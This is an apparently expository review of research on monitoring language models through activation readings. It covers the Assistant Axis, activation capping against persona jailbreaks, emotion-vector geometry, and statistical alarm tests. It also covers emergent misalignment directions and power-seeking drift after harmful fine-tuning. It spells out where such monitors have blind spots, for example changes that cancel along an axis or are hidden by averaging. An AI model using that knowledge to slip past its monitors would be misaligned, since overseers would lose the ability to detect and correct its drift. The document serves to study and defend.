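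A fall in the reading matters for safety only if harmful behaviour follows. To test whether it does, the researchers had a model answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful question, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. They used 2,750 opening turns and followed each with 440 harmful questions. Lower readings on the first turn went with a higher rate of harmful answers on the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude. Squaring these correlations shows that the reading accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

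Readings near the assistant end very rarely preceded harmful answers, whereas low readings preceded both harmful and harmless ones. The clearest case is the angel and the demon, which lie about equally far from the assistant along the axis, although the demon gave more harmful answers. They would be like the reviewer and the tutor in the two-dimensional example. An alarm on the axis would treat the angel and the demon alike at any threshold.

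One end of the axis is a particular character, the assistant, and the other is an average over everything else. When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the assistant end, the models took on different personas. Qwen tended to claim a human life, and in the role of an economist it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. When steered further, Gemma and Llama both began to write in mystical, theatrical prose.

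The finding of a low rate of harm near the assistant end is also limited, because the experiment varied only the role prompt and so tested models that had taken on another character. It did not test a model that gives dangerous advice in the manner of a helpful consultant.

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, use several directions even for one persona. They train a classifier to detect the persona in the activations, remove the direction that the classifier relied on, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than chance. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scaling down all these directions together significantly suppressed five of six personas. But a single direction, computed as a difference of means, suppressed three of the six more strongly, including refusal. Neither this experiment nor that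 of Lu and colleagues tested whether a second reading would have separated the angel from the demon.

Lu and colleagues also turned the axis into a safeguard, which they call activation capping. It raises the reading to a minimum value τ whenever it falls below that value:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. With τ = 5, capping moves an activation with a reading of 3 by 2 units along the axis and leaves one with a reading of 8 unchanged. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of readings over 912,000 responses, which was close to the average for default replies. Capping 8 layers of Qwen or 16 of Llama cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. These jailbreaks assign the model a harmful character, so capping along this axis should work best against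 them.

### Disposition or topic

A dishonesty reading may change during a discussion of fraud even if the model's disposition does not. Readings on the assistant axis fell during discussions of certain subjects, so those drops may also reflect the subject rather than a change in disposition.

Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used each one to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change since the previous reply. Readings tended to be high after requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits, and low after users disclosed something painful, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

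The 10% figure does not show that messages hardly move the model. If every message were unrelated to the one before it, a message that explained 53% to 77% of the position would explain only half that share of the change, about 27% to 39%, because the other half of the variance would come from the previous reply. The measured figure is lower still. That would happen if conversations stay on one subject, because successive replies would then have similar readings, leaving little to predict in the difference between them.

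Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. They also point out that the message depends on the conversation so far. A user who has written about loneliness for ten turns will probably do so again in the eleventh, so the regression cannot separate the effect of that message from any lasting effect of the first ten. A cleaner test would end a therapy conversation and a coding conversation with the same message, so that the message could not be the cause of any difference in the readings.

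One of their case studies comes close to such a test. The researchers told Qwen to act as an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its reading dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought the reading back into the assistant's range. The researchers then asked for help obtaining a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the repeated attempts, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The model's willingness to help therefore changed along with the reading, which we would not expect if the reading measured only topic. However, this was a single conversation, and the passport question differed from the earlier ones.

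Evidence also suggests that character and topic are separable in principle. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares sets of eight directions that capture differences in persona, topic and writing style across several domains. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the persona set overlapped by 0.097 with topic and by 0.182 with style. Both overlaps are small, but the overlap with style is more than a hundred times what random directions would give. Because these directions differ from the Assistant Axis, the result shows that a monitor could largely avoid measuring topic, but not that the Assistant Axis does so.

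The language of the prompts also changes the axis. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the Assistant Axis of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages from translated prompts. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Axes from two independent runs in the same language had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so noise explains only a small part of the differences.

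More seriously for monitoring, the default assistant fell below the English capping threshold in all 30 other languages. An alarm calibrated in English would therefore go off just because a user wrote in another language, and capping would alter the model's ordinary replies in those languages. The default assistant generally fell further below the threshold in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation 0.831).

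Part of this gap may be a real difference in disposition, since earlier studies found models easier to jailbreak in such languages. But the behavioural difference that Yoo and colleagues measured was small. When they steered away from the assistant along a language's own axis, the rate of harmful assistance was only 2.1 percentage points higher than when they steered along the English one. So the English axis keeps most of its effect on behaviour in other languages, even where its readings need a new baseline. Separate baselines for different topics would also help, because a low reading in a conversation about grief means more if it is low compared with other conversations about grief.

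### Valence and arousal

Sofroniew and colleagues applied PCA to their 171 emotion vectors. The first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. Psychologists call these two dimensions valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is), and often treat them as the main dimensions of human emotion. The correlations with human ratings given earlier, 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal, are for these two components and use the 45 emotions that have ratings.

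Sofroniew and colleagues regard this as a sanity check and expect that a much simpler model might give similar results. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) provides some support for this expectation. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories to the original design and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Before the first layer, where the model has only looked up a vector for each token, the correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence and 0.18 for arousal. Two-thirds of the way through the model, it was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Much of the valence axis is therefore already present in the token vectors, while the arousal axis depends on processing by the layers.

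The shares of variance in Gemma, 26.7% and 13.4%, were also close to those in Claude. Elsewhere, as in the two small models described earlier, valence has been easier to reproduce than arousal. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 27 emotions from a collection of labelled texts and compared the components of Llama 3.1 8B with the model's own ratings of each emotion word. The first component matched valence closely, but no single component matched arousal well. The table gives the correlations. Those from van der Ben and colleagues and from Sun and colleagues are for the layers that gave the best results.

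| Study | Model | Emotions | Valence, first component | Arousal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 171 | 0.81 | 0.66 (second component) |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 171 | 0.72 | 0.67 (second component) |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 171 | 0.76 | 0.45 (second component) |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 171 | 0.83 | 0.41 (second component) |
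| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.54 (any single component) |

Some of the trouble with arousal comes from how PCA works. In Hollowell's data, the third component explained 11.6% of the variance, nearly as much as the second. If two components explained exactly the same amount, any two perpendicular directions in their plane would explain the variance equally well. When the amounts are close, a small change in the data can rotate both components. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found arousal in a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer.

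Sun and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of several components to the arousal ratings, which raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.87. Fitting several weights to only 27 ratings was bound to improve the correlation somewhat. When they applied the resulting axes to 44,728 English words, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. They attribute the weak result for arousal to the lack of context around single words.

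Valence and arousal together account for 41% of the variance among Claude's 171 emotion vectors. A monitor that kept only these two readings, even if both were perfect, would miss the other 59%. It would give nearly the same output for any two emotions that are about equally pleasant and equally intense.

### How the list shapes the components

The first component depends on which vectors someone chooses to put into PCA. Suppose the list in the earlier example also included a parliament at (24, 3) and a teenager at (0, 21). The mean stays at (12, 12), but the variance along (0.6, 0.8) falls from 100 to 67, and the variance along (0.8, −0.6) rises from 25 to 92. The old second component is now the first, although the activations of the original four characters have not changed.

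Something similar happens in real models. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the same 240 questions as Lu and colleagues but with 75 social roles at five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to global figures such as the president of the World Bank. In Qwen3-8B, the first component ran from individuals to institutions and explained 52.6% of the variance. The default assistant lay near the middle level. The direction from small-scale to large-scale roles had a cosine of only 0.23 with the Assistant Axis in this model, and 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B.

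The difference between collective and individual characters was the second component in Lu and colleagues' results for Qwen and Llama. It became the first component on a list designed to vary in that difference. The first component therefore reflects what varies most in the list, which may not be what matters most about the model. The finding that resemblance to the assistant comes first depends on a list with many characters unlike an assistant, such as ghosts and bards.

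The share of variance also depends on the list, so 52.6% for social roles and 26% for emotions do not show that character is simpler than emotion. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the first component explains 30% to 46% of the variance in models that process both images and text, but they used only six emotions. Subtracting the mean from six vectors leaves at most five components, so each explains at least 20% of the variance on average.

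In their study, changing the material that represents the emotions also affected how the vectors arrange them more than changing the model did. They scored how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the six emotions, with 1 as a perfect match. The median score was 0.99 for different models given the same material and 0.90 for one model given different material. In one collection of face photographs, for instance, disgust was closer to happiness than in other material.

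Shortening a list can change the principal components as much as replacing it. When Hollowell repeated the PCA with only the 45 emotions that have human ratings, arousal no longer aligned with the second component. Hollowell therefore does not count arousal as replicated, despite the correlation of 0.67 on the full list.

PCA's components must also be orthogonal, so PCA cannot return two trait directions that are not. Suppose a model varies independently and equally along two directions, (1, 0) for honesty and (0.6, 0.8) for kindness, which have a cosine of 0.6. PCA returns a first component halfway between them, (0.89, 0.45), with 80% of the variance, and a second for the difference between them, with 20%. The first looks like a strong general factor of good character, even though we assumed two separate traits. The right angle between the components is no evidence that a model keeps two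 properties separate, because PCA produces it whatever the data.

Finally, researchers have to name the components themselves. Lu and colleagues chose names by looking at the roles at the two ends of each component, and they put question marks after their names for the third, such as "solitary" to "relational" in Gemma. They say that a more rigorous interpretation would need steering experiments and quantitative tests. Emotions can at least be compared with human ratings, but there is no standard scale for how solitary an archaeologist or a composer is.

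Qin and colleagues did more to test whether the name they gave an axis fits. Five people who had not seen the results sorted the 75 roles into levels. They agreed closely with one another, and the levels kept the same order along the axis when their labels were used. Steering towards the institutional end also raised Llama's score for the scale of its answers from 2.00 to 3.17 out of 5 on questions that invited a local answer. On general policy questions, Qwen's score rose only from 4.90 to 4.98, because it was already near the maximum.

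## Which changes one reading or many readings can detect

Even a well-named axis gives only one number, and many different changes in a model can produce the same number. The geometry of the measured directions determines which changes produce the same readings and which don't affect the readings at all. For other changes, chance variation determines how often the monitor raises an alarm.

### Blind spots

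If the trait directions for dishonesty, sycophancy and hostility are at right angles to one another, three numbers describe any change in these traits, one for each direction. A summary axis that weights the traits equally is (1, 1, 1)/√3. Its reading of a change is the sum of the three numbers divided by √3.

| Change | Length | Axis reading | Squared length off the axis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (3, 0, 0) | 3.00 | 1.73 | 6 |
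| (1, 1, 1) | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0 |
| (2, −1, −1) | 2.45 | 0 | 6 |

A large rise in dishonesty alone and a small rise in all three traits give the same axis reading, much as the angel and the demon did on the Assistant Axis. The third change is longer than the second, but its parts cancel along the axis, so the reading doesn't detect it. The reading equals the length of the change times the cosine of the angle between the change and the axis, so only a change that points the same way as the axis registers at its full length.

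The three trait readings distinguish all of these changes, but they miss anything outside the span of the three directions, which is the set of vectors we can make by adding multiples of them. If activations have a fourth dimension, the change (0, 0, 0, 5) leaves every trait reading at zero. The 171 emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 add up to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions. In a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, that would be 7.4% of the 2,304 dimensions, and seven traits would span 0.3%. A change in a random direction would have, on average, that share of its squared length inside the span. The share should be higher for real changes, because they are not random and researchers choose traits where they expect trouble, but even a long list of traits can miss some changes.

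If the summary axis lies in the span of the trait directions, its reading is a weighted sum of the trait readings and adds no information to them. Researchers build the Assistant Axis from characters rather than from a list of traits, so part of it may lie outside the span of a given trait set. In that case, it could detect a change that every trait reading misses.

### Broad changes and narrow ones

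A trait set that contains the axis reading can still be worse at raising alarms, because every extra reading adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a monitor has 25 trait readings, each with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. It raises an alarm only for increases, and at most 5% of unchanged models may trigger one. The noise in a single reading exceeds 1.645 in 5% of cases.

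The average axis is the sum of the 25 readings divided by √25, which is 5. The sum has a variance of 25, so dividing by 5 returns the noise to a standard deviation of 1. The alarm threshold on the axis is therefore 1.645.

If each of the 25 traits used the same threshold, 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%, of unchanged models would trigger at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each trait gets 0.05/25 = 0.002. This raises each trait's threshold to 2.878 and lowers the overall false alarm rate to 4.9%.

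Now let every trait increase by 0.6. With Z for the noise, the axis gives:

25 × 0.6 / 5 = 3.0

P(Z > 1.645 − 3.0) = P(Z > −1.355) = 91%

Each corrected test has only a small chance of an alarm, and even 25 of them do not add up to much:

P(Z > 2.878 − 0.6) = P(Z > 2.278) = 1.14%

1 − (1 − 0.0114)²⁵ = 25%

If instead one trait increases by 4 and the others stay put, the axis reading increases by only 4/5 = 0.8. The results reverse:

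Axis: P(Z > 1.645 − 0.8) = P(Z > 0.845) = 20%

That trait's own test: P(Z > 2.878 − 4) = P(Z > −1.122) = 87%

The axis is therefore better at detecting weak changes across many traits, and the trait set is better at detecting strong changes in a few. The axis has an 80% chance of detecting a change when all 25 traits move by 0.5 or when one trait alone moves by 12.4. A trait's own corrected test has the same chance when that trait moves by 3.7.

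When a change of the same length, 3, is divided equally among four traits, each trait moves by 1.5 and both methods detect the change 33% of the time. The separate tests do better when fewer than four traits share the change, and the axis does better when more than four do.

The detection rate is only 87% partly because the developer doesn't know which trait will change, and reading all 25 requires a higher threshold. A developer who expected that particular trait to change could read it alone, with a threshold of 1.645, and would detect the change 99% of the time.

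In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports a case where an average hid a drop in one dimension. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on harmful medical advice and had another model judge its behaviour. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven dimensions of alignment did not change, but the score for declining unneeded resources and influence fell by about 18 percentage points. Because picking the largest of several changes tends to exaggerate its size, Kaplan then tested that dimension with new questions. On these, the score fell by 12 points (95% interval 8 to 17).

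These scores measure answers rather than activations, but averaging works the same way for both. If one of seven scores changes, the average changes by a seventh as much. If the scores have equal and independent noise, averaging divides the noise by only √7, or about 2.6. A 12-point drop in one score is then as hard to detect in the average as a 4.5-point drop would be in that score alone.

### A joint test on the whole profile

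A monitor can also test all 25 readings at once without averaging them. Hotelling (1931), in *The Generalization of Student's Ratio*, introduced the standard way to do this, now known as Hotelling's T². It measures how far a set of readings lies from its normal position, relative to the normal noise:

T² = zᵀ S⁻¹ z

z is the list of changes in the readings, and S is the covariance matrix of their noise. If the noise is independent across readings and has a standard deviation of 1, T² is the sum of the squared changes. Otherwise, S⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy readings and accounts for correlations in the noise.

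Hotelling later applied T² to the quality control of wartime bombsights, in *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (1951). Test bombs missed by more across the flight path than along it. If the standard deviation is 2 across and 1 along, a bomb that lands 3 units too far along has T² = 9, and one that lands 3 units to the side has T² = 9/4 = 2.25. For normal bombs, T² exceeds c with probability e^(−c/2), so the 5% threshold is 5.99 and only the first bomb is suspect. The boundary is an ellipse, which encloses less area than a circle that holds the same share of normal bombs, so a bomb with an unknown defect is more likely to land outside it. Hotelling recommended the ellipse when nobody knows what form a defect will take, but noted that it is not the best test for every kind of defect.

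With 25 readings of unit noise, the joint test's statistic, T², averages 25 in an unchanged model, and its 5% threshold is 37.7. Moving every trait by 0.6 adds 25 × 0.36 = 9 to the average, and the test detects this change 32% of the time. Moving one trait by 4 adds 16, and the test detects that change about 60% of the time. In both cases, the joint test's detection rate falls between those of the summary axis and the separate tests.

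The joint test does best on broad changes with mixed signs. If 12 traits rise by 1.2 and 12 fall by 1.2, the axis reading does not move, so it raises an alarm only 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. The corrected tests detect the change 44% of the time, or 51% if they also cover decreases. The joint test detects it 96% of the time. Post-training produced a change of this type in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where quiet emotions rose and expressive ones fell.

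However, the joint test needs a good estimate of the covariance S. With 25 traits and a covariance estimate based on 100 degrees of freedom (roughly 101 reference measurements), the threshold rises from 37.7 to about 54. With 30 degrees of freedom it is about 480, and below 25 the formula does not work. If each reference measurement requires a separate training run on harmless data, a joint test on 171 emotions would be very expensive, whereas a summary axis requires estimating only one variance.

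An alarm from T² also does not identify which trait moved. Engineers have tried to split the statistic into a contribution from each variable, but *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (2009) points out that there is more than one way to split it. T² is also weak at detecting small changes. According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), this weakness led engineers to develop charts that accumulate evidence over time. For example, averaging 16 independent measurements would cut the noise to a quarter, making a change of 0.6 as visible as a change of 2.4 in a single measurement. Successive checkpoints from one training run are not independent, so averaging them would reduce the noise less.

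### Thousands of readings

Statisticians call a change dense if it affects many readings and sparse if it affects few. In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) worked out which test is best as the number of readings p grows. They compared a joint test on the sum of the squared readings with a test on the largest single reading, which works like the Bonferroni correction.

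If only one of p readings changes, the joint test needs a change that grows as p^(1/4) to detect it, while the largest-reading test needs only about √(2 log p). For 10,000 readings, these are 10 and 4.3. The average axis is far less sensitive than either test because it divides that change by √p, which is 100 here. These figures come from growth rates, not exact thresholds, so they are of little use for a set of 25 readings.

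The joint test is close to the best possible when at least about √p readings change, which is 100 out of 10,000. The largest-reading test is the best when at most about p^(1/4) change, which is 10. Between 10 and 100, both can miss changes that a test called higher criticism would detect. Donoho and Jin (2004) developed it from an idea of the statistician John Tukey in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. It counts how many readings exceed a cutoff and compares the count with what noise would produce. Among 10,000 unchanged readings, about 455 would exceed 2 in size, with a standard deviation of 21. A count of 540 is therefore about four standard deviations too high, even if no single reading stands out. The procedure tries many cutoffs and keeps the count that is the most standard deviations above its expected value.

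This test is hardly necessary for 25 or even 171 trait directions. It could help with sparse autoencoders, which can produce many thousands of readings, but its simple form assumes that the noise in each reading is independent, and neighbouring components may have correlated noise.

### An axis and what it leaves unexplained

Chemical plants have long combined a few summary readings with a measure of everything the summary misses. Applied to a single axis a, the method splits a change x into two parts:

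reading = x · a

Q = ‖x − (x · a) a‖²

Q is the squared length of the residual, the part of the change that lies off the axis. In the three-trait example, (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the same reading, but Q is 6 for the first and 0 for the second. The change (2, −1, −1) has a reading of zero but a Q of 6, so Q detects it.

Nomikos and MacGregor (1995), in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes*, tested the approach on 55 batches from a DuPont polymer reactor. Sensors recorded ten variables at 100 points in each batch, and laboratory quality results took 12 hours or more. Two principal components were enough to identify six abnormal batches. Batch 49 looked normal on both components but had a large residual. It had departed from the usual pattern during a period when most variables barely move, and that period had almost no weight in the components. Principal components are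 fitted to past variation, so a new kind of fault tends to appear in the residual.

Four other batches with poor or borderline quality looked normal on every measure. Nomikos and MacGregor concluded that the problem had not shown up in the ten variables, and suggested bad raw materials as a possible cause. A monitor of activations would likewise miss a change that appears only at layers or on prompts that nobody records.

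Setting an alarm threshold for Q requires knowing how large residuals normally are. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) derived an approximate threshold from the covariance matrix V of the residuals, which Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Standardized Q-statistic for improved sensitivity in the monitoring of residuals in MSPC*, write as:

Q_lim = θ₁ [1 − θ₂h(1 − h)/θ₁² + z√(2θ₂h²)/θ₁]^(1/h)

θ₁ is the sum of the variances along V's principal directions, θ₂ is the sum of their squares, θ₃ is the sum of their cubes, and h = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²). For 24 residual dimensions with unit noise, every θ is 24 and h is 1/3. With z = 1.645, the 5% threshold is 36.4, which agrees with the exact value.

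Plain Q gives a residual of a given size the same weight everywhere, even where residuals that large are rare. Westerhuis and colleagues instead divide each residual by its standard deviation in normal batches. In a simulated reactor with impurities in its feed, this raised a faulty batch that plain Q had missed above the 95% limit. They take the normal residuals from batches not used to fit the model, because a model fits its training data too closely, which makes new data look abnormal by comparison.

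Engineers still use both measures. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends using T² and Q together, and *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses the pair as its industry benchmark. The table compares this approach with the others on the 25 readings. The axis and the residual each have a false alarm rate of 2.5%, which keeps the total near 5%.

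| Change in 25 traits | Average axis | Any of 25 corrected tests | Joint test | Axis plus residual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All rise by 0.6 | 91% | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Four rise by 1.5 | 33% | 33% | 32% | 36% |
| One rises by 4 | 20% | 88% | 60% | 53% |
| 12 rise and 12 fall by 1.2 | 5% | 44% | 96% | 93% |

Adding the residual to the axis lowers detection of the broad change by 6 percentage points but raises detection of the narrow and mixed changes by much more. Separate tests are still the best choice for a single large change, and they also identify which trait changed.

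A monitor could instead compute the residual over the whole activation, which would cover changes outside the span of any trait set but add noise from every extra dimension. In Gemma-2-2B, with independent unit noise in all 2,304 dimensions, the residual would need a change of length about 15 to reach the 91% detection rate that the axis reaches with a change of length 3.

Scaling the residuals helps if some dimensions normally vary little. *MaRS* (2026) does this for the internal representations of neural networks, giving the most weight to the directions where normal residuals vary least, but it is meant to detect unusual inputs, not changes in the network. *Zero-Direction Probing* (2025) applies a related idea to changes in language models, using only directions along which the original model's activations do not vary. Any activity in those directions shows that the model has changed.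 The work is purely theoretical. Almost any fine-tuning would probably produce some activity there, so a developer would still have to find out whether the change matters.

### Harmful and harmless changes

Kaplan read the seven traits of Nghiem and colleagues in Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning it on 6,000 medical answers, with the harmful share varying from 0% to 100%. The power-seeking reading increased steadily with the harmful share. But fine-tuning on correct answers alone also shifted the reading, by about twice as much as the extra shift from harmful answers, without making the model's behaviour less aligned. An alarm based on distance from the original model would therefore go off after either kind of training. To remove the shared part of the change, Kaplan compares each model with one given the same amount of training on correct answers.

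The experiment also suggests that the training seed can add much more noise to such readings than the choice of test prompts. Resampling the 115 test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3% of the full effect (the difference between fully harmful and fully correct training), while repeating the training with a different random seed changed some readings by up to about 20%. A monitor whose thresholds reflect only the variation between prompts would flag much of the variation between seeds as real drift, and would use the wrong S in a joint test.

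Despite their poor specificity, the readings detected a change that a behavioural test missed when Qwen3.5-9B reasoned in writing before answering. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers scored within 1.2 points of the one trained on correct advice in the test of self-interest, but with reasoning off it scored 30.4 points lower. Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, and in this model the power-seeking reading had already made 71% of its full shift. The readings therefore agreed with how the model behaved with reasoning off.

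### When a trait reading adds to the summary

Educational testers face a similar choice when they decide whether to report a subscore, such as one for mathematics, alongside a total score. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) proposes reporting an observed subscore only if it predicts the candidate's true subscore with less error than the total score does. The true subscore is the average the candidate would get over many equivalent tests.

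Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, apply this to a test for trainee teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. They rate predictions from 0 (always guessing the average) to 1 (no error). The subscore's rating equals its reliability, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the test.

| Subject | Prediction from the subscore | Prediction from the total |
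|---|---:|---:|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics score meets the criterion. The total is a better guide to a candidate's science ability than the science score, because it draws on four times as many questions and candidates who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others. In a survey of 25 tests, 16 had no subscore that met the criterion. Simulations suggested that, to meet it, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correcting for noise.

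The same arithmetic applies to trait readings. Suppose there are 25 traits, and each trait's reading has a reliability of 0.70. If the true traits have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the sum of all the readings predicts any one trait with a value of 0.79, which is better than the 0.70 from the trait's own reading. If the correlation is 0.5, the sum's value falls to 0.50 and the separate readings are worth keeping. A developer could estimate reliability by repeating training runs with new seeds, as Kaplan did. Both values are estimates, so a small difference between them may be due to chance. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) adds significance tests for this reason.

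A summary score and a specific score can sometimes be used together. Sinharay and colleagues describe a candidate who scored 12 points in mathematics, where the average was 19.4, but had a nearly average total. The mathematics subscore alone gives an estimate of 13.1 for the candidate's true mathematics score, the total alone gives 18.3, and a weighted combination of the two gives 14.4. Across all candidates, the combination predicted better than either score alone in all four subjects, with values from 0.79 to 0.87.

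Haberman's criterion uses a subscore's average error over all candidates, but a safety monitor has to find rare cases. A dishonesty reading might follow the summary axis in nearly every harmless checkpoint, and so fail the criterion, yet be the only reading that changes in a dangerous one. The useful signal would then be the gap between the reading and the value predicted from the axis. Sinharay and colleagues warn that such gaps tend to be unreliable in existing tests, because subtracting what two scores share leaves mostly noise. A developer can therefore trust a change that appears in only one reading only if it is large.

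## One axis against seven traits during fine-tuning

In the calculations above, a single axis detects broad changes better and a set of traits detects narrow ones better, so the choice depends on how fine-tuning moves a model. If every harmful dataset moved it in the same direction, one axis along that direction would be enough. Work from 2025 suggested that this was nearly true. Nghiem and colleagues then compared one axis with seven trait readings on the same checkpoints. Their seven-trait monitor did much better, but the number of readings explains less of the improvement than the headline figures suggest.

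### A shared misalignment direction

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found a single direction for a model's misalignment by taking a difference of means over its activations. They did the same for models fine-tuned on other harmful datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues could also suppress misalignment in one model with a direction taken from another.

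Later work found that the models share components as well as directions. Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, by how far each one pushed the activation along that copy's misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three copies. Restoring the top five heads' original outputs reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers had little effect. The test used only nine prompts.

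*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that part of this structure exists before any harmful training. Removing the original model's persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked all of the harmful learning, not just its spread to other subjects.

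Much of this evidence comes from models trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues found that the agreement depends on the format of the data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a mean cosine of 0.77 across layers, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. In Qwen2.5-32B, the medical direction had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from training on unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. When they rewrote those tastes as code functions with the same content, the cosine fell to −0.12. Some of what the advice-trained models share may therefore come from the question-and-answer format.

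Removing the wrong direction can increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. There is thus no single misalignment direction for all training data, and an axis built from advice-trained models could read near zero on a model that learned misbehaviour from code.

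### The fine-tuning runs

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They measured seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence. They took a direction for each trait from each original model and kept these directions fixed.

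Calibration, which here means fitting the monitors, used four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, school mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests that the assistant obeys. Testing used three held-out datasets: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. Each model was fine-tuned on each dataset three times with different random seeds, using 1,000 examples per run. This gave 624 calibration checkpoints from 48 runs and 468 held-out checkpoints from 36 runs.

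None of the LoRA-trained models passed the 6% danger threshold when trained on the number sequences, so all 217 dangerous held-out checkpoints come from the two advice datasets. The calibration data already included bad medical advice. Based on evidence from Li and colleagues, these advice datasets should all move a model in similar directions, which makes the test easier.

The labels are also noisy near the threshold. Nghiem and colleagues asked 72 questions at each checkpoint. If all 72 answers are usable, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6%, which counts as safe, and five give 6.9%, which counts as dangerous.

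### How correlated directions inflate the first component

Nghiem and colleagues built the axis by applying PCA to the drift profiles at the end of the 48 calibration runs. The first component explained 78.6% of the variance. Its largest weights were 0.60 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness, and power-seeking had a weight of −0.31. The calibration runs moved models towards being less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. The component barely changed when any one dataset was left out, with a cosine of at least 0.989 with the original in every case.

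A large first component does not by itself show that the models drifted in one main direction, because overlapping trait directions can produce one from random drift. Let the rows of a matrix D be the seven directions, so that a drift x has the readings r = Dx. If x is random, with the same variance σ² in every dimension, the covariance of the readings is:

Cov(r) = σ² D Dᵀ = σ² G

G is the Gram matrix, the table of cosines between every pair of directions. Suppose each pair has a cosine of 0.3. G then has 1 on its diagonal and 0.3 everywhere else, and it stretches the profile in which all seven readings are equal:

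G (1, …, 1) = (1 + 6 × 0.3) (1, …, 1) = 2.8 (1, …, 1)

The drift in this example has no preferred direction, yet the first component explains 40% of the variance (2.8 out of a total of 7). If the seven directions were orthogonal, it would explain 1/7, or 14%. For K directions with a common cosine ρ, the share is (1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K, which follows from a formula in *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017).

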